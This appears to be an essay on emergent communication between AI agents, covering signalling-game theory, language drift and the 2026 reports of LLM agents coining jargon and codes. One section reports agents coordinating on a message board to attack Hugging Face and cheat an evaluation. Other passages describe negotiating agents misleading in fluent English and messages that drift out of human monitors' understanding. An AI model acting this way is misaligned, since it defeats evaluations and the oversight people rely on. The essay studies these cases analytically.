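|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | m1 | a1 or a2 | 1/2 |
| s2 | m1 | a1 or a2 | 1/2 |
| s3 | m2 or m3 | a3 | 1 |

The average payoff is 2/3. It would be 1 if the sender reserved m2 for s2 and the receiver answered m2 with a2, but both would have to change. Suppose the choices within each row are equally likely. If only the sender switches, to m1 in s1, m2 in s2 and m3 in s3, the receiver's action is right half the time in s1, never in s2 and always in s3, so the average falls to 1/2. It also falls to 1/2 if only the receiver switches.

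Huttegger and colleagues ask how often such arrangements arise. They imagine a large population of senders and another of receivers, in which successful rules spread:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [W(Sᵢ) − W(S)].

Here xᵢ is the share of senders using rule Sᵢ, W(Sᵢ) is the average payoff of that rule, and W(S) is the average payoff of all senders. The receivers follow the same equation. Sender and receiver always earn the same, so the average payoff never falls and the populations always converge to a steady state.

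With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a perfect protocol. With three, about 4.7% of random starting points led to pooling in simulations. The game theorists Simon Huttegger and Christina Pawlowitsch separately proved that pooling attracts a set of starting points of positive size whenever there are more than two equally likely states. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) concludes that his results only partly support the thesis that evolution leads to communication. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", and in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* he asks how far that claim generalises.

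Some pooling arrangements are fragile. If all senders use m3 in s3 and never use m2, and all receivers answer m1 with a1, then m2 is available for a new meaning. Newcomers who use it for s2 earn 2/3 with everyone else and 1 with each other, so they spread. Occasional random changes of rule, called mutations, help populations reach states like this. In simulations with 1% or 0.1% mutation, the large populations always ended close to a perfect protocol. Huttegger and colleagues could analyse this mathematically only for part of the three-state game, so it remains a conjecture for the whole game.

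They also simulated smaller populations, in which chance matters more. The table shows the share of runs that ended in perfect or nearly perfect signalling.

| Senders and receivers (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

The remedy, mutation, lowered the average payoff because some individuals were always following a random rule. In the successful runs, the average was about 0.98 with 1% mutation and about 0.90 with 5%.

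These figures may not apply to neural networks, which don't choose from a short list of rules. For single learners, the proof about Skyrms's urns covers only two equally likely states. If one state is much more common than the other, even complete babbling can be stable in the population model. Pooling is easy to detect when researchers know the best possible score, since an average of 2/3 in a game that allows 1 shows that something is wrong. But the score can't distinguish between two perfect protocols with different labels, because both score 1.

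### When the sender wants something else

In most experiments on emergent communication, the agents share one reward. Exceptions include Jaques and colleagues' apple-collecting agents and the players in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs, and have studied what happens to such messages when interests differ.

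Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider a sender that observes a state t and a receiver that chooses an act affecting both of them. In the standard example, t is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the act to equal t, the sender wants it to equal t + b, and each loses the squared distance between the act and its preferred act. Let the sender's bias b be 0.05.

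Exact reports cannot survive. If the receiver believed them, the sender would report 0.55 when the state was 0.50. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect tells the receiver only which interval contains the state. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the acts that follow the two messages, so the act it wants there must lie halfway between them. With t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on as the boundaries, this gives

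tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each interval wider than the one before it by 4b, or 0.2. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, so at most three fit.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's acts | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |

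If the conflict of interest, b, is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. How coarse the messages are depends on b, and the coarseness remains even when both players get better at the game. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect steps in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

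Sender and receiver are both better off with three intervals than with one, so players who can coordinate have a reason to choose the finest partition. The theorem also depends on a one-dimensional state. *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), gives an example with two dimensions. A seller has two goods, knows how much the buyer would value each, and cares only about making a sale. The two values and the buyer's value of not buying are random numbers between 0 and 1. Without talk, the buyer buys with probability 1/2. If the seller truthfully names the better good, the probability rises to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie. Players with conflicting interests can therefore still communicate informatively if they can find a question on which their interests agree.

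The agents' interests can also conflict completely, as when the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver is wrong. In equilibrium, both do only as well as they would by babbling. But learners may not reach an equilibrium. If the sender happens to send m0 mostly in s0, the receiver will learn to answer m0 with a0. The sender then does better by using m0 in s1, the receiver learns the new pattern, and the sender changes again.

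In *Deterministic chaos and the evolution of meaning*, the philosopher Elliott Wagner examined a game like this, with three states and payoffs resembling rock-paper-scissors. The populations never settled, and their behaviour was mathematically chaotic, yet their messages carried some information. By Skyrms's standard such messages have content, though it keeps changing. They have no functional content, because no equilibrium keeps the rules stable. Wagner's result gives no reason to expect the same from agents with a shared reward, because their average payoff can only rise, at least in the population model.

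### "The state is A" or "do act A"

Even a perfect and stable protocol has two natural translations. Under Protocol A, m0 raises the probabilities of both s0 and a0 from 1/2 to 1, so we can translate m0 as "the state is s0" or as "do a0". Philosophers call the first reading indicative and the second imperative.

Ruth Millikan argued that many simple signals are both reports and orders, and called them pushmi-pullyu representations. A hen's food call tells her chicks that there is food and summons them to it, and nothing in the chicks' behaviour separates the report from the order. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* similarly describes the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games as "hybrids between assertions and directives", and notes that Lewis had seen the problem himself.

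Lewis suggested asking which player has discretion. If the sexton hangs lanterns by a fixed rule and Revere decides how to respond, one lantern means "by land". If Revere has fixed orders and the sexton decides which defence the town needs, the same lantern means "prepare the land defence". Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, considers the meaning of signals in these games unclear enough to need more work, and extends the models to explore whether the distinction between indicatives and imperatives can arise at a basic level. Kevin Zollman has also tried to separate them.

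When states and acts don't match one to one, a message can identify one more precisely than the other. Suppose a0 is right in both s0 and s1, and the sender emits m0 in both. Then m0 identifies the act but leaves two possible states, so "do a0" is the more precise translation. Suppose instead that a drone reports a fire to two receivers, a fire engine that must drive towards it and a bus that must avoid it. The same message leads to opposite acts, so "the fire is in the north" is a better translation than "go north".

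The message could also be translated as an order, "fire engine, go north; bus, stay south", which fits everything the two vehicles do but needs a new clause for every new receiver, while the report stays the same. If a new receiver can use the message for a job that no receiver had in training, that is a further reason to prefer the report. Such tasks are rare in the experiments described so far, which usually have a single receiver with one job.

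### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that this sort of ambiguity affects all language. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate "the same", and a different translation of "the same" can make up for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that several complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would be no fact about which is right.

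The argument mainly assumes that only behaviour counts as evidence about meaning, and that translators can always compensate for an odd choice by changing other translations. It applies easily to trained agents. If all the red objects in a simulated world are square, m0 may fit "red" and "square" equally well. Researchers can fill this gap in the evidence by adding a red circle. But "red object" and "red surface of an object" are harder to separate, because no scene contains one without the other.

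Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount that Lewis developed his account of convention partly in reply to Quine, who had attacked the idea of conventions of meaning. But the signalling game mainly addresses a different worry, that people would already need a language to agree on one. It shows how a code can arise without prior agreement, and leaves open which translation of the code is correct.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Gareth Evans developed a better reply, based on how words combine. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they refuse, translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" explains their usage more simply. Quine could also adjust the translation of "white", but the adjustments become increasingly contrived. This reply doesn't work for agents that send single symbols, because they don't combine them.

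Another reply is that researchers aren't limited to observing behaviour. They can change one internal value in a trained network and see what happens, which no field linguist could do with a speaker. This can show, for example, whether the sender's message depends on the colour or the shape of a red square. It can't distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because the same internal detector would respond to both. The remaining ambiguity probably doesn't matter. If two translations lead to the same predictions in every situation anyone can set up, an overseer who uses the wrong one will never be misled about what the agents will do.

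### What the best short message is about

Chauhan and Bera study agents that share a reward and can send only a few bits at a time. Their first theorem is that an optimal message depends on the receiver's advantage, which is how much better some of the receiver's actions are than others, and not on the sender's view as such.

Suppose a sender sees a parcel's colour, weight and destination, each with two equally likely values, for a total of 3 bits. The receiver just has to choose between two chutes according to the destination, so it needs 1 bit. If the channel holds only 1 bit, a message about the colour leaves no room for the destination.

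The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal message also varied with something irrelevant to the receiver's choice. We could replace it with one drawn at random from the messages the sender uses for the same advantage. The receiver would act just as well, but the message would carry less information, so the original could not have been the best use of a limited channel.

In a small example that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, perfect communication adds 0.20 to the reward, and the optimum is 1. A code designed to reproduce the sender's observation earns 0.9064, which loses 47% of what communication could add. They note that the percentage depends on the example.

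The theorem implies that the distinctions that matter are those between the receiver's choices, so labelling symbols by what the sender sees may mislead us. But it applies only when the channel is too small to carry everything useful. In a larger channel, a sender can add the parcel's colour to every message without losing any reward, and researchers often provide thousands of symbols. The theorem also describes the best possible protocol, which training may not find. Chauhan and Bera predicted that their drone's symbols would track the direction the vehicle had to steer and not the fixed sector of the goal. Compared with always guessing the most common answer, knowing the symbol improved guesses about the sector by 17.6 percentage points and guesses about the direction by 16.7. They consider this consistent with the theorem, but it supports only the part of their prediction about direction.

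A second theorem concerns long tasks. If the agents' beliefs recover from errors as new observations arrive, the reward lost to short messages grows in proportion to the length of the task. If errors persist, the loss can grow with the square of the length. Losing reward in a long task therefore need not mean that the messages themselves are bad.

### When only the labels are free

Chauhan and Bera's third theorem states when all optimal protocols are the same apart from their labels. The main conditions are that

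- the channel is too small to carry everything that matters;
- the tasks are varied enough to make every distinction count;
- no two different ways of grouping the situations earn exactly the same reward.

Both agents must also know the protocol and the task. Any two optimal protocols then draw the same distinctions, and a dictionary can translate between them.

In tasks with several steps, translating the messages may require a different dictionary for each context. Suppose both agents can see a clock. They can use m0 for "left" and m1 for "right" on even steps and swap them on odd steps without losing any reward. An observer who doesn't know about the clock would find no information about direction in the symbols. With four symbols and four contexts that both agents recognise, a single protocol has 24⁴ = 331,776 such relabellings.

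The condition about ties is easy to overlook. Chauhan and Bera checked it by listing every protocol in a small example with different numbers of symbols.

| Symbols | Best possible reward | Optimal protocols that differ in more than labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.950 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1 |

With three symbols, the channel is still too small, but there are two different optimal groupings, and no dictionary translates one into the other. The estimation game with numbered cards shows how such a tie can arise. With two messages, the best code groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. With four, every card gets its own message. With three, one pair of neighbours must share a message, and the reward falls equally whether the pair is 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, so adding the third message makes the code less certain. If the cards were numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, the tie would disappear, because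 confusing 1 with 2 would be the smallest error.

The theorem implies that strangers could understand trained agents that reached the optimum, but the drones and vehicles described earlier did badly with partners from other runs, even after relabelling. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the lack of data on the later contexts. A simpler reason may be that the theorem's first condition did not hold. Their engineered sender succeeded in 99.9% of games with four symbols, so the channel was probably large enough for nearly everything that mattered. The four sectors were also arranged symmetrically, which can produce ties.

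### What could be fixed

More training can help only when the agents are not yet at an optimum. Agents that are babbling or pooling are not, but continuing the same training may not be enough, because neither agent gains by changing alone. To improve, an agent needs some randomness or a partner that already uses the missing distinction, as in Chauhan and Bera's runs that began with a trained receiver.

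Richer tasks can settle more of what a message means. Unequal stakes, new combinations of features and rewards for near misses break ties between groupings of objects that would otherwise earn the same reward. Using several receivers with different jobs can separate reports from orders. But researchers have to design the tasks with the ambiguity in mind, because just adding more objects to a discrimination game doesn't break the ties. Where conflicting interests make messages coarse, researchers can't fix that without changing the payoffs or finding a question on which the agents agree. They can narrow Quine's indeterminacy of translation until the remaining translations differ only in ways that affect no prediction.

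Longer training and more varied tasks do not determine which symbol gets which meaning. If two symbols take equal effort to send, swapping them in both agents' rules leaves every reward unchanged. For m0 to mean the same thing to agents that have not trained together, something besides the reward has to treat the symbols differently. For example, one symbol could take more effort to send, or the agents could train with a partner that already has a language.

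## What happens when the agents already know a human language?

A language model, a network trained to predict text, starts with most of the meanings of English in place. Two such agents don't need a chance success to start communicating, because "red" already refers to red things for both of them. We have to ask whether their words keep those meanings. When agents are trained or run for task success, the way they use a language they already know can change, which is called language drift.

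Reward for the task does not prevent drift. If both agents swapped "red" and "blue", they would win as many games as before. Starting from English makes this swap an unlikely result, and researchers can make it more unlikely still by subtracting a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the sender's current policy, π₀ is its policy before reward training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

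Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.1, a win is worth 1, and the original model called a red object "red" 99% of the time and "blue" 1% of the time. A sender that now always calls it "blue" incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 0.46 per message. The swapped code therefore earns 0.54 while English earns almost 1, so the two codes no longer earn the same reward.

A subtler change incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the receiver must choose between two photographs of dogs by the sea, one dog facing left and the other right, and the original model mentions "the beach" and "the sand" equally often. The agents could settle on "beach" for dogs facing left and "sand" for dogs facing right. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07, and the success rate rises from 50% to 100%. Every message is good English and true of the picture, but a person reading it could not tell which way the dog faces.

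### The Facebook negotiators

The best-known case of drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?*, which Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech published in June 2017. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a network to imitate almost 6,000 negotiations between people, then used reward to improve it as it negotiated with a copy of itself.

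When the researchers updated both copies of the agent, the messages moved away from English. In one widely quoted message, an agent wrote "balls have zero to me" and then repeated "to me" several times. To prevent this, the researchers kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people. The fixed agent still interprets "hats" as hats, so the learning agent does worse if it uses the word differently. The learning agent still found ways to mislead in good English, such as pretending to want a worthless item in order to give it up later.

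SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how news outlets turned this into a story about Facebook shutting down an AI in fright because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, worked hard to correct the story. The researchers had not rewarded the agents for keeping to English, and the reported shutdown was a change to the set-up of an experiment.

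Batra also gave a reporter an example of how such messages could work, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five of an item. Nobody published a test of whether the number of repetitions affected what the partner accepted. Agreement between the agents wouldn't show that the repetitions carried meaning either, since both could see which items were on the table, and a habit such as "the first speaker takes the hats" produces deals without any informative message. The case is good evidence that reward can pull agents away from English, but not that they had a new code.

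### Fluent, true and misleading

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela used two agents that had already learned to translate. One translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. The researchers then trained them together to improve only the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English became a worse translation of the French.

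The second agent never saw the French, so it must have relied on the English messages, as the listener does in a referential game. The negotiation experiment leaves open whether the agents relied on each other's messages. In the translation experiment, comparing the English messages with human translations also measures how far the code had moved from English.

Lee, Cho and Kiela tested two constraints on the first agent, and combining them worked best. One rewarded sentences to which a language model assigned high probability. This protects fluency, but "a black cat" is as fluent as "a black dog", so the first agent could write "cat" for a dog and the second could learn to translate "cat" as "Hund". The other scored each sentence against a photograph of the scene, so a sentence about a cat would score badly if the photograph showed a dog.

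In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman distinguished several kinds of drift and proposed ways to measure each. The invented messages below show the main differences, for a photograph of a black dog facing right on a beach.

| What drifts | Message | How the partner reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "dog dog black on on beach" | As a description of the dog |
| Literal meaning | "a white cat on a sofa" | As a description of the dog |
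| Use | "a dog on the sand" | As "the dog facing right" |

A spelling and grammar check would catch the first message, and comparing the second with the picture would expose it. The third passes both checks, but it uses an ordinary word in a new way that only the two agents share. The only sign of this is that a person in the partner's place does worse than the agent did.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman also proposed a training method that prevents much of the drift in form and literal meaning. A language model with fixed weights writes several candidate descriptions, and reward trains only the choice among them. In a referential game with pictures, agents trained this way communicated better with people than agents trained by the other methods tested. But the method still leaves the choice between "beach" and "sand" to reward.

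### Reward or prompt

In all three of those studies, reward changed the agents' weights. In the cases that made news in September 2026, the agents were finished language models that were only prompted with text instructions. Companies had trained these models earlier, partly by reward, but not on these tasks with these partners. Anything the agents agreed on during the experiments had to be in text they could reread, such as the record of earlier messages.

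Some of the earlier problems are easier when the agents already know a human language. If we erase the record of earlier messages, a prompted agent should go back to ordinary English, whereas an agent trained by reward keeps its code in its weights. An observer can also read the same record as the agents and see when somebody first used or explained an expression.

Reports on these cases use the word "language" for rather different things:

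| | What happens | Example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | A known expression gets shorter | "BP" for "blood pressure" | The full form |
| Jargon | Known words get a special use | "clean null" for a confirmed absence of any signal | A definition |
| Code | Arbitrary strings replace things the users could already say | "@D8fB" for an instruction | The key |
| New language | New words combine by rules of their own | Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created from the late 1970s | To learn the language |

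"Clean null" and "@D8fB" both come from the 2026 experiments. The boundaries aren't sharp, because an abbreviation that nobody can expand any more works as a code.

### GlossoGen and the sick alien

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which language models must talk to complete tasks together. In the main task, SaveVeyru, two agents try to treat a sick cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours. One agent is with the alien but knows nothing about its medicine. The other is a doctor who knows the medicine but relies on the first agent to report the symptoms and the effects of each treatment. The alien gets worse the longer they take to communicate. *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (Schmidt Sciences, 2026), a post by the platform's lead researchers, also describes a game of Spot the Differences.

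The agents began in English, and nobody asked them to encode anything. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news article, reports that in one experiment a full-sentence instruction shrank to "@D8fB" within several rounds. The other agent still understood the string and acted on it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the resulting systems as compositional. They also describe the word formation as productive, meaning that parts of words can form new words, as "-ness" does in English.

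They found that such systems appeared only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on strong models, and could agree on conventions in a "postmortem" after a round. The postmortem sets these agents apart from those that learn from scratch, since agents that already know English can use it to tell each other what a string will mean.

SaveVeyru gives fairly good reason to think that receivers depend on the messages, because each agent lacks something the other knows. For example, a doctor that ignored the reports couldn't tell which symptoms it was treating. The evidence that different agents interpret the expressions the same way is also better than in most work on trained pairs. New agents learned an existing system just by seeing it in use, and they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models could do this too, although they could not have started such a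 system.

It is harder to decide whether these are new languages or heavily compressed English. Being unreadable doesn't settle the question, because chess notation is also opaque to outsiders and we don't usually call it a language. Players write "Nf3" for moving a knight to the square f3. The notation is short and compositional, since a player can read a move that nobody has written before, but it does only one job and every string translates into something players could already say. "@D8fB" began as an English sentence and looks like a similar notation. The evidence for word formation favors calling these new languages, but how strongly depends on whether the rules let agents express things they had never agreed on in English.

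The pressure for brevity doesn't determine the code either. The 62 English letters and digits, counting capitals separately, can form 62⁴ ≈ 14.8 million four-character strings, far more than a doctor needs. Separate groups therefore have many equally short codes to choose from, unless they all build their codes from the same English words.

The lead researchers worry mainly that people won't be able to read the agents' messages. People monitor agents partly by reading these messages, and they may need to take over from an agent during a task, which they can't do without understanding the earlier messages.

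### Emergence's simulated towns

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) complain in *Emergence World* that most tests of agents resemble exams that take minutes or hours, while real agents may run for weeks. Emergence, a New York company, built its platform in response, with no communication task in mind. In the company's second large experiment, eight towns of ten agents ran for 16 days with access to real news and more than 120 tools. Seven towns each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture.

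Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports the share of messages that the researchers could not understand. In the towns with the highest shares, the share rose steeply within the first few days.

| Model in the town | Messages the researchers could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | up to about 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | up to about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | more than 40% |
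| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | below 5% for almost the whole run |
| Grok 4.3 | town collapsed on the fourth day |

The researchers did work out what some expressions meant. In the GPT town, "clean null" (863 uses) meant a verified absence of signal that counted as evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" (1,065 uses) to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed town, a "cold read" (1,472 uses, or about nine per agent per day) was an independent check that settled a dispute. Agents used a phrase about the ledger remembering nearly 5,000 times to warn that past actions would count against an agent.

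By the distinctions above, this is mostly jargon. The researchers could not interpret other phrases, such as "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for keeping something too long, so the sentence may mean that a charge on hoarding, together with a shared memory of who did what, creates a control that nobody can dodge. But we can't check this reading, and another agent in the town may have understood the sentence differently or understood little of it.

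Headlines went further. The title of Fernández de Lis's article attributes a purpose to the agents. Euronews' headline was *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), but the article summarises the same findings as shorthand and new word meanings. By November, Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) used "dialects" in its title instead, and "jargon" in its summary.

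The physicist Andrea Baronchelli has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, finds the shared expressions real and unsurprising, because agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can avoid repeating explanations. Nobody had instructed the agents to coin expressions or rewarded them for it. But he objects that nobody has shown the agents inventing an entirely new language or hiding their conversations on purpose. He also notes that each town ran only once, so the table doesn't show whether Gemini agents are generally harder to follow than Mistral agents.

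Showing that agents have a secret language requires evidence that the agents can interpret the messages and that outside observers can't. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, a study of models that handle both pictures and text, defines covertness this way. Emergence's percentages concern only the outside observers, so they don't show that the other agents understood the messages. Baronchelli also notes that some of the technical jargon had no clear referent. If a phrase refers to nothing in particular, its receivers can't be using it to learn something definite. We would also need to know how much of a human team's chat an outsider could follow after the team had worked together for a week, and I expect that share would be well below 100% too.

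Counting uses has a similar limit, because it records only what senders do. Language models tend to repeat phrases they have just read, so an expression can spread through a town without anyone acting on it. In seven towns, the agents were also copies of one model. They may have interpreted a new phrase the same way because they had the same training, much as agents in self-play adapt to their own partners. The mixed town is better evidence, since different models adopted "cold read" there. If those agents treated a dispute as closed after a cold read, receivers acted on the expression. A direct test would change or remove the expression in some messages and check whether disputes still ended.

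### A message board with consequences

Another case shows more clearly that agents acted on shared terms. During evaluations, OpenAI agents came to share a message board, and some used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attempt to cheat an evaluation. According to Baronchelli's account of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, the agents had conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files and leaving messages for particular agents. They came to act on words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and when some agents impersonated others, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

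HOLD and STOP mean roughly what they do in English, so receivers didn't need to learn their basic meaning from each other. The agents' conventions covered who could use the words and what happened next. This is at most jargon that people can read. But it helped the agents coordinate an attack, and the barely readable sentences from the towns are not known to have done that.

### Signalling games with language models

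The towns and the message board are too complicated to show why a particular expression caught on, but controlled games can separate the causes better. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef had language models learn an artificial language and use it in a referential game. The models were prompted, not trained by reward. The languages were holistic at first, meaning that each word stood for a whole object and its parts had no meaning. They became more structured through use, and two models could communicate successfully with them.

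The researchers then passed each language down through generations, so that new agents learned from the output of earlier ones. The languages became easier to learn, as they do in similar experiments with people, but some vocabularies also degenerated, with too few distinct words for the objects. This is the pooling described earlier. A language with only one word would be very easy to learn, but a receiver could not use it to tell objects apart.

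Simon Kirby, one of the researchers behind GlossoGen, had found with colleagues that when people use artificial languages, having to learn the language from someone else favours few words, having to be understood favours many, and the two pressures together favour words with reusable parts. This suggests treating GlossoGen's short codes with some care, because pressure for efficiency alone could reward agents for dropping distinctions. A short code is only impressive if receivers can still tell apart everything they need to.

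In a referential game, the receiver's choices show whether it can interpret the message. Buscemi and colleagues had models exchange numbers without assigned meanings to test directly whether the messages affected cooperation, and found no consistent effect. Models in the Naming Game face an easier problem. Baronchelli and Damon Centola ran a human version in 2015, in which two people saw the same face and earned a reward if they gave it the same name. They could see their partner's choice but not the whole group's. In well-mixed groups one name spread to everyone, while in more restricted networks local names could survive.

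Baronchelli and colleagues later found that groups of language models also reach shared conventions this way, and that a group can develop a bias that no single model had. But both players already know which thing they are naming, so a shared name in this game is more like the convention of driving on the right than a message. For the name to convey information, one player would have to see something that the other can't.

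## What evidence would establish what a message means?

Showing that a symbol has a certain meaning requires ruling out several other explanations, and no single test rules out all of them. An invented game illustrates which test rules out which explanation.

A scout and a runner play on a 13-by-13 grid. The goal is equally likely to be four squares north, east, south or west of the centre. Only the scout sees the goal. The runner starts within one square of the centre, sees its own position and the scout, and has time to visit only one of the four sites. The scout sends one of ten symbols, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if the runner finds the goal.

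A runner that guesses wins 25% of games, while the trained pair wins 96%. The scout sends symbol 7 in 97% of games where the goal is in the north and in 1% of other games, so the researchers propose that 7 means "the goal is in the north". But the symbol might mean "go north", or the runner might ignore it and watch where the scout walks.

### Where proposed meanings come from

Researchers often propose meanings by inspecting messages and scenes by eye, but several methods are more systematic. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a method for translating agents' messages into English. People and agents play the same game separately, and the method matches each agent message with the English phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation.

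Given the scout's habits in our game, a listener who gets symbol 7 should be 97% sure of north, because 0.25 × 0.97 / (0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.01) = 0.97, with 1% for each other site. Suppose that when people play, "it's up north" leaves a listener 94% sure of north, with 2% for each other site, while "north or east" leaves 48% for each of those two sites and 2% for each of the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs is about 0.01 for the first phrase and 0.63 for the second, so the method chooses "it's up north". Real games have too many situations to sum over, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the divergence from a sample.

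Andreas and colleagues also considered comparing messages by what listeners do, but chose to compare beliefs because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what agents communicate. Suppose a listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" for a large hexagon, and its language has words only for shapes with few sides and shapes with many. If "few" is the word that makes it pull the right lever, a translator that matches only actions will describe the hexagon as having few sides. They proved that comparing beliefs gives up little reward. If the average divergence is at most D, a listener that makes the best use of the translations loses at most √(2D) of a reward that runs from 0 to 1, which is 0.14 when D = 0.01.

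However, the method can't distinguish between our two readings of symbol 7. People who start near the centre could say "go north" or "it's in the north" in exactly the same games, so both phrases produce the same belief. The calculation also uses only the sender's habits, so it would still translate symbol 7 even if the runner ignored it.

Andreas and colleagues tested the translations in games with colours, pictures of birds, and two cars that have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. In the driving game, a listener read a translated agent message and guessed which of two situations the sender had been in. It guessed correctly 57% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly chosen translations and 85% for two agents that shared a code. The listener was a simple model of human judgement, which agreed with real people in 77% of cases. They also translated a person's messages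 for an agent driving the other car. The cars completed 67% of drives with these translations and 64% with random ones, so driving success hardly tests translation quality.

When messages have several symbols, researchers first have to identify which groups of symbols work like words. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) gives an algorithm that starts from a list of messages and the properties of the scenes they accompanied. It finds the run of symbols and the property with the highest mutual information, records them as a pair, deletes that pair from the list, and repeats. Suppose s goes with a square, st with a square containing a cross, and ct with a circle containing a cross. After the algorithm pairs t with the cross and deletes both, s appears twice with a square and c once with a circle.

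Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages generated from known units, with complications such as synonyms and noise symbols. It recovered the units better than older methods from machine translation. On English picture captions, it paired "cat" with cats, but lower in the list it paired "sink" with toothbrushes. Sinks and toothbrushes appear in the same photographs, and the algorithm has no other evidence about what "sink" means. Emergent protocols have no list of correct units to check the results against. In the five that Boldt and Mortensen analysed, units averaged 1.5 to 3.1 symbols, so treating every symbol as a word would be unsafe.

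Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm that groups messages by a property of the picture, such as "the first shape is a square", and finds positions where the symbol never changes within the group. It also records combinations of positions that vary together, and discards positions that have the same symbol in every message. In one version of their experiment, seven of the ten positions never changed, the algorithm found no rule for how the two shapes in a picture were arranged, and receivers picked the right picture only about 24% of the time. With real photographs, receivers succeeded about 95% of the time, but one sender's rules tied whole patterns of eight symbols to single values such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues didn't send messages built from these rules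 to a receiver, so the rules are still hypotheses about senders.

### Testing symbol 7

The next table lists seven tests of the proposed meaning, with invented results.

| Test | Result that supports "the goal is in the north" | Result that counts against it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the meaning, then check new games | 7 in 97% of games with a northern goal, 1% of others | 40% and 20% | A chance pattern |
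| Train again with the scout out of sight | Pairs win 95%; silent pairs win 25% | Silent pairs win 90% | A side channel |
| Swap in a message from another game | Wins fall to about 25% | Wins stay at 96% | The runner ignores messages |
| Insert 7 when the goal is elsewhere | Runner goes to the north site in 95% of games | Runner wanders | Any wrong message confuses the runner |
| Start the runner at the northern edge | It walks south to the north site | It stays at the edge | "Go north" |
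| Show the scout a picture without a goal | 7 is no more common than other symbols | 7 appears whenever the top of the picture is bright | A feature that accompanies northern goals |
| Send 7 to runners from other training runs | They go to the north site | They go anywhere | A code private to one pair |

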